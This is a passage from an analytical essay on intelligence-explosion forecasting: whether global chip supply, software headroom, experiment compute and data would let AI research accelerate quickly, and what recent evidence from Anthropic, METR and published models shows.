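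- Training a human-level AI takes 10^24 FLOP or less.

He estimated that if training can't be spread out like this, the AI could use only a tenth to a hundredth of the world's computing power, and each round would take 10 to 100 times as long.

His figures are much more compatible with a takeoff that lasts months. Even if reaching human level takes 10^26 FLOP, an AI using all one million GPUs could have climbed two levels in a little over four months.

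### The same calculation with 2026 chips

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If computing power has grown at that rate since Cannell wrote in spring 2023, it is now about 60 times his figure, or 6 × 10^27 FLOP a day:

| Training run | All chips, 2023 | All chips, 2026 | A tenth of the chips, 2026 |
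|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 28 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 12 days | 4.6 hours | 1.9 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 116 days | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 10^29 FLOP | 3.2 years | 19 days | 6 months |

The 2026 columns are extrapolated rather than based on a count of chips. They could easily be two or three times too high, because Cannell's figure of one million was an upper bound.

If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, as Cannell estimates, an AI with all of today's chips could train the next two levels in about two days. With a tenth of the chips, it could train the first level in two days and the second in another 19 days. On this estimate, the supply of chips no longer rules out a takeoff within a week.

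But that estimate is probably too low. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model did not come close to human level. Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 FLOP for an AI that can do all of an AI company's research. Starting from 10^28 FLOP, the next level would take 19 days even with every chip in the world, longer than the 12 days in Cannell's example. Developers have used the extra chips to train larger models, so the limit in days has changed much less than the number of chips.

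Spreading training across the world also matters less than it did. At its peak rate, the 100-megawatt Rubin site described earlier could perform 1.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations a day, or 6 × 10^25 at 8 bits. Those figures are about a seventh and more than half, respectively, of what Cannell thought all the world's top GPUs could do.

The most important assumption in Cannell's calculation is that software stays the same. If each new model made training ten times more efficient, the next level would take no more computation than the last. He considers such large gains unlikely, but for separate reasons described earlier.

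### Ways around the limit

The commenter Mishka expected AI researchers to improve their models mostly by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and by combining existing parts, with only occasional large training runs. Cannell replied that GPUs can train a language model on existing text very efficiently, but are much slower at letting it gather its own experience. He thought models will need large runs to gain lasting new knowledge as long as that is true. Mishka answered that fine-tuning also produces lasting knowledge.

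Another commenter expected each generation to take a few months and improve on the last by less than a factor of two, but still predicted a roughly hundredfold gain in 6 to 12 months. That gain would take at least seven generations, which would have to average less than two months each to fit within a year. A hundredfold gain in that time is a fast takeoff by most people's standards, but much slower than the one Cannell was arguing against.

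Davidson and Houlden checked how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. They assumed that training runs have to become half as long each time the pace of research doubles. An AI can shorten them by using some of its efficiency gains to train faster instead of training something more capable. By their rough estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles, and retraining raises this to six. Including retraining hardly changed the results of their simulation.

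AI could also get more chips, or design better ones. Some of Cannell's critics correctly argue that he has to rule out every route to takeoff, while they need only one that works, but that route also has to be quick. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold increase in chips takes almost two years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software in its research almost immediately. The case for takeoff within a year therefore depends mainly on software.

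### How an intelligence explosion speeds up or fizzles out

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers make its software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Further improvements are harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so the first three take 2, 6 and 18 papers. With one, two and four copies working, those doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, software would become infinitely good after eight months.

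Fast takeoff depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than research gets harder. Eth and Davidson measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the two examples, r is about 0.6 and 1.7.

The brain's efficiency doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. It matters only because software can't really become infinitely good, and the brain is one source of evidence about where the limit lies. Davidson and Houlden added such a limit and ran the model many times, choosing four numbers at random from these ranges:

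| Number | Meaning | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How many times faster software improves once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to research (r) | Doublings of software for each doubling of total research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Gains from parallel work (p) | Doublings of the pace of research when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
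| Headroom | Orders of magnitude left before software reaches its limit | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The initial speed-up applies when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect progress to be only about eight times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and would have no more computing power for experiments. Most of their estimates, including those from a survey of five AI researchers, were higher, but they chose eight partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easy improvements.

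At the middle value of p, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%. Together, p and r determine how the time per doubling changes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

With both at their middle values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. At the top of the range for r, each doubling takes 14% less time, and at the bottom it takes 37% more. As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero, so even an explosion that starts fast eventually stops.

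Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI would make at least three years' worth of progress, at the recent rate, in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3. These probabilities are probably too low because they assume that the number of chips stays the same. However, the ranges behind them are largely guesswork.

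### What if there isn't much headroom?

Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, 3 orders of magnitude of headroom last three years and 13 last thirteen. But an intelligence explosion would change the rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so making software progress eight times as fast would make AI progress as a whole four times as fast as it has been, even without any new chips. Each order of magnitude would then take three months at first:

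| Pace | 3 orders of magnitude | 13 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rate | 3 years | 13 years |
| Four times as fast, steady | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| Four times as fast, each order taking 20% less time than the last | 7 months | 14 months |
| Four times as fast, each order taking 20% more time than the last | 11 months | 12 years |

Headroom determines how far progress can go, while the initial speed-up and the returns to research largely determine how fast it goes. With 3 orders of magnitude of headroom, AI improves a thousandfold within a year in all three faster cases, then stops improving. With 13, the same thousandfold gain takes just as long, but the remaining gains could take anywhere from a few months to more than a decade.

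A thousandfold gain might not be enough to make AI vastly superhuman. Davidson and Houlden cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that a millionfold gain (6 orders of magnitude) would take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each AI's lead over the best human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a typical expert.

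Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude includes 2 to 6 that AI would gain just by catching up with the brain. If the brain were already the best possible learner, only those 2 to 6 would remain. Ten years of progress in one year would then be impossible. Three years of progress in one year could still happen over most of the 2 to 6 range, though progress would slow as AI approached the brain's efficiency.

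A fast takeoff needs a large gap between the first human-level AI and the best possible one. That gap can exist even if the brain is efficient, as long as the first human-level AI is not. Cannell expects that AI to need about as much computation for training as a brain does, which would leave it little room to improve before it matched the brain's efficiency. If he is right about this and also right that the brain is efficient, there is hardly any room for an explosion driven by software. If he is right only about the brain, there could be room for a short one.

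Small headroom also makes progress slower, because progress speeds up only while r is above 1, and r falls below 1 sooner when there is less headroom. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero as the headroom is used up, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the headroom. With 11 orders of magnitude of headroom, progress speeds up for nearly two of them, but with 4 it speeds up for less than one.

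The middle value of r, 1.2, also depends partly on how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden lowered it from 1.7 because they expect software to use up about 3 of its remaining 10 orders of magnitude of improvement by 2030. If only 5 remained instead of 10, the same calculation would give about 0.7, and progress would slow from the start. However, they warn that r might stay high until software is very close to its limit.

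Even an r of 0.7 can allow a lot of progress. In an example from Eth and Davidson, software's first doubling takes a month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. A big enough initial speed-up can produce a year of rapid progress without any further acceleration.

### Running out of experiments

An intelligence explosion could also stall for reasons unrelated to the brain. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher could run far fewer experiments.

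How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. They add that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for larger models from very small ones.

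Some new methods help only at large scale, so software might improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing. Forethought suggested in 2026 that it might improve only half as fast, which would halve r. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Halving these gives 0.6 to 0.95, so progress would slow down in all three areas. But Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a similar reduction for the fixed amount of hardware, so it would be wrong to halve it again.

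Some evidence supports a reduction of about this size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others which found that the efficiency of the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones, so it took more than twice as long to double for small models. On the other hand, AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of their computing power would slow them down by only 40%. Their estimate favors an explosion, but it is a guess about conditions they haven't worked under.

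Uneven progress could also slow takeoff. Suppose training involves two steps that each use half the computation, and AI reduces the computation for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to produce spurts of growth that slow down once the improved parts no longer limit progress.

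### Running out of data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Developers can train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers, but training in fields such as biology may require slow and expensive experiments.

Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less computation and less data, so the explosion doesn't depend on a growing supply of either. AI researchers could also invent a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does. They would develop it on tasks inside a data centre, but learning methods often work well outside the field they were designed for. The transformer, for example, was designed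 for text and also works for images and sound.

Forethought expects two problems. First, people can currently supply examples of expert work, but an AI that has surpassed human experts would have to produce better examples itself. Second, AI now learns about its own technology from millions of articles and programs that people have written, but there would be almost none about a method it had just invented. An AI that needs many examples might therefore understand its own inventions poorly.

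According to Forethought, these data problems would make every step take longer without changing whether each step is faster than the last. Two steps that would have taken four months and one month might take six months and six weeks, which is still an acceleration. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

This works only if the delay is about the same proportion of each step. If each new method were harder to learn from a few examples than the last, the delays would grow and might cancel the acceleration.

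A commenter raised a related objection. Good research depends on taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and researchers have to keep updating it as their field changes. If an AI learns much less from each example than people do, its taste might not keep up with its own discoveries. The commenter therefore thought there was a good chance that an intelligence explosion would be difficult or impossible until AI learned about as efficiently as people.

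If the commenter is right, the brain's efficiency makes an early takeoff less likely, because AI would have to match that efficiency before an intelligence explosion could begin. AI's other advantages, such as its speed and the number of copies a company can run, might make up for weaker learning, but nobody has tested how well they would when the field keeps changing.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

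AI companies now use AI for a large part of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees went from writing code by hand, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

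Spending on coding agents has risen too. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the typical researcher's use cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August. According to The Decoder, METR assumes that human research work costs $150 an hour, so $600 is half the cost of an eight-hour day.

These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster their research has become. AI could write 80% of the code and still leave researchers waiting for experiments to finish. It could also do a lot of work that people wouldn't have thought worth paying for.

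Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the effect on research itself, to see whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. For that to happen, better AI has to make research more productive, the research has to produce better software, and the software has to improve AI enough to keep the cycle going.

They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a single scale. By their calculation, the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would have to become about four times as productive, but at the estimated rate it would become only 2.4 times as productive.

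This suggests that AI is speeding up research, but not by enough to start an explosion. The gain per point also appears to be rising, so the result could change. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably getting closer.

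METR ran a more direct test, with less impressive results, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small further improvements. The program was already highly optimized, which made the test hard, but an AI driving an intelligence explosion would also have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones were gone.

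*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several researchers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot can't reach any higher, it speeds up the harvest for a while and then stops helping. To sustain an intelligence explosion, each new generation of AI would have to reach higher branches than the last.

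We may not be able to tell from the pace of progress alone when AI improvements start to amplify one another. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and AI can also progress rapidly without it. A better test would be to measure how much each new model speeds up the research that produces the next one.
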